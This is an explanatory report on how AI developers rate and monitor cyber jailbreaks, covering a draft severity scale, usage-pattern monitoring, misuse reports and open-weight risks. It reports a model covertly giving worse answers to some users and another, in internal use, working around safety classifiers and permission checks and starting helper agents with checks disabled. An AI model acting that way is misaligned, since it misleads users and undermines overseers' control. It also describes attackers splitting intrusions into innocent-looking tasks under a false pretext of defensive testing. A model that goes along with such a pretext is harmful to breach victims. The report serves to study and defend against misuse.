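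Red teamers had therefore missed a small gap, as Anthropic had warned they would. The two sides disagreed about whether a gap of this size justified withdrawing a product from all its users, and more red teaming would not have settled that. They needed an agreed way to judge severity and a quick comparison with other models before anyone issued an order. Anthropic says it had already confirmed by the evening of the shutdown that GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same.

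UK AISI's result arguably deserved more attention than Amazon's. A jailbreak that works on long agent tasks as well as single answers could expose much more of what Mythos can do, and the institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic still went ahead with the release, relying on monitoring to catch whatever got through.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

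Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work.
- Breadth is how many kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
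- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A published jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets 0.

The assessors add up the scores and convert the total to a level. They can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the total understates the danger, for example because the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no repair is possible soon. If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

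*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by many Java programs that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to point out the flaw before anyone else knew of it, capability gain would have been high, because no scanner or other model could have done so. Even if the jailbreak had worked for nothing else and scored 0 on breadth, assessors could have raised the level because of how many servers were at risk.

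If someone used the same jailbreak today and got the same answer, capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would fall to CJS-0, because every scanner would already detect the flaw. Only the tools available to everyone else would have changed.

By this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably be CJS-0 too, since weaker models produced the same results. Anthropic had argued for that conclusion in June and later helped write the scale. Measuring what a jailbreak adds is still sensible, because withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the result depends on who chooses the comparison models and how hard they try to get the same help from them.

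CNAS proposes four axes of its own for rating jailbreaks: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft, separates a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long agent task. UK AISI's first and later results differed in this way. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it, so that no developer would rate the flaws in its own models.

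Software security has had a common severity score, CVSS, for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how organisations misused it by fixing flaws in order of score, without checking whether anyone was exploiting them or which machines they affected. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal deadlines for fixes on CVSS. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because a jailbroken customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral body such as OWASP to maintain the jailbreak scale, rather than the companies whose models it rates.

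### Watching use without reading every conversation

A developer cannot read millions of conversations, and most users would not want it to. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that looks for patterns across them instead. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The tool then groups similar summaries, has a model describe each group, and discards groups with too few users. Staff see the descriptions of the remaining groups, such as "help with job applications", and how common each group is.

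Clio revealed a network of accounts that were writing spam to manipulate search results. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, so a filter that judged each one separately would have passed them all. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups with the requests its classifiers had flagged. The classifiers had wrongly flagged players of *Dungeons & Dragons* who were discussing combat, and had missed some harmful material that users asked the model to translate.

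Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it also hides a lone attacker. For its most capable models, Anthropic therefore keeps all business customers' traffic for 30 days. Its staff can use these records to investigate attacks spread over many requests and to find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk* notes that consumer subscriptions already had a retention period. Anthropic says it logs each time a person looks at the data, doesn't train models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

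### What the misuse reports describe

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. European and Californian rules require developers to tell officials about some serious incidents, but these public reports are voluntary.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. The victims included health care providers and emergency services. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for this kind of activity and added a new way to detect it.

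That November, Anthropic described a larger operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a real security company, and had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about 30 targets, and the attackers broke into a few of them. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection and improving its classifiers.

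In both cases an agent worked through many steps, so testing it with single questions would have revealed little. When Anthropic later trained Fable 5's hacking classifiers, it gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. Anthropic does not say that the 2025 attacks led to this choice, but the choice is consistent with them.

After release, Anthropic also found large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It gave Fable 5 a classifier that detects such attempts and passes the requests to Opus 4.8.

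OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Most were using AI to speed up existing methods, and OpenAI saw no sign that its models had given them new kinds of attack. In February 2026 it described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, and a red team would have counted that as a success and ended the test. But the user later returned for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

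These reports cover only the people the companies caught and chose to write about. They show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is or how many attackers the companies missed.

### Bounties, outside tests and complaints

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, where researchers can submit hacking jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. 0DIN, which also accepts jailbreaks for bounties, already had its own severity score. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scale from 0 to 10, based on how many models and subjects a technique works for and how dangerous the answers are.

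Outsiders also test released models uninvited. *A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Fable 5 resisted automated attacks better than Opus 4.8. The paper, apparently an early version of Franco's study of Claude models, is dated June 15, less than a week after Fable 5's launch.

Some public claims of jailbreaks turn out to be weaker than they look. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of the model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the published answers came from other models and the rest contained only general information that was already public (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The hacker had got the model to stop refusing, but the classifiers, which are separate from the model, were still running.

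Red teamers look for harmful requests that filters let through, so it is mostly customers who find the harmless requests that filters stop. Security workers joked on launch day that Fable 5 would not do basic defensive tasks. The writer of the Resilient Cyber newsletter triggered the classifiers while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks. Complaints like these show where a filter goes wrong, but not how often, because most people who get a worse answer never report it.

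Developers' complaints led Anthropic to change one safeguard within two days. At launch, as *Behold Mythos!* mentions, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers to some questions about building advanced AI. It did this without notifying the user, and developers objected that they could not know whether a poor answer came from the model or from a hidden safeguard. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, Anthropic admitted that it had made the wrong trade-off and switched to openly passing such questions to an Opus model. The system card records the change on June 11.

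The Amazon episode and the complaints about blocked security work had longer-term effects. In September, Anthropic let all users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code. It still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often than defenders. The card for Fable 5.1 has a section, missing from the June card, on how the safeguards treat vulnerability finding and defensive coding. It also uses the new scale to report no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out jailbreaks at the high level or below.

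Within three months of the shutdown, Anthropic was offering everyone a more capable model that would do, without a bypass, much of what Amazon's researchers had needed one to get.

### What tests and live use each reveal

In a test, the developer knows what the attacker tried and can count the failures. It can also remove the safeguards or simulate a situation too dangerous to wait for in real life. Live use shows what people want from the model, which innocent requests the safeguards block, and how attackers combine the model with other tools, as in the 2025 break-ins.

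Some failures are too rare for most tests to catch. While Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5.1, monitors caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with those checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs monitored. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a red team would need about 30,000 runs that resemble real work to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

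A developer watching live use sees only what its monitors detect. When Pliny announced his jailbreak, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. But a method that evaded the classifiers might also have evaded the review. Unlike red teamers, who report their successful attacks, criminals have every reason to hide theirs.

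Evidence from live use also comes late. Anthropic learned about the extortion scheme after the criminal had stolen the data, and its new classifier could help only later victims. The most useful thing a developer can do with such a case is turn it into a test for its next model. OpenAI does this more broadly by replaying past conversations.

### Open-weight models after release

All of this depends on the model running on computers that the developer controls. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within five hours of the government's order, then add a classifier and switch it back on. If Anthropic had published the weights, people would have kept running their copies without the classifier.

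The developer of an open-weight model sees no traffic from downloaded copies and has no accounts to ban. A company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, but anyone with enough hardware can run the model themselves. Researchers can still report flaws, and the developer can fix them in the next version, but attackers can keep using the old one. People can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, as with the uncensored Qwen models that Franco used to attack Claude.

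Export controls are no better at reaching copies people have already downloaded. Moonshot, which is based in China, has published the weights of its Kimi K2 series. In Anthropic's retest, its Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, while Uren thinks it somewhat likely that open-weight models will have similar abilities in a year or two.

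If they are right, the Log4Shell reasoning will apply to whole classes of attack. Once anyone can download a model that does what Mythos 5 does, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 will drop to CJS-0 because they will no longer add to what attackers can do. Hospitals and banks will be in more danger even as the scores fall, so governments will also need to measure what attackers can do with all the tools available to them.
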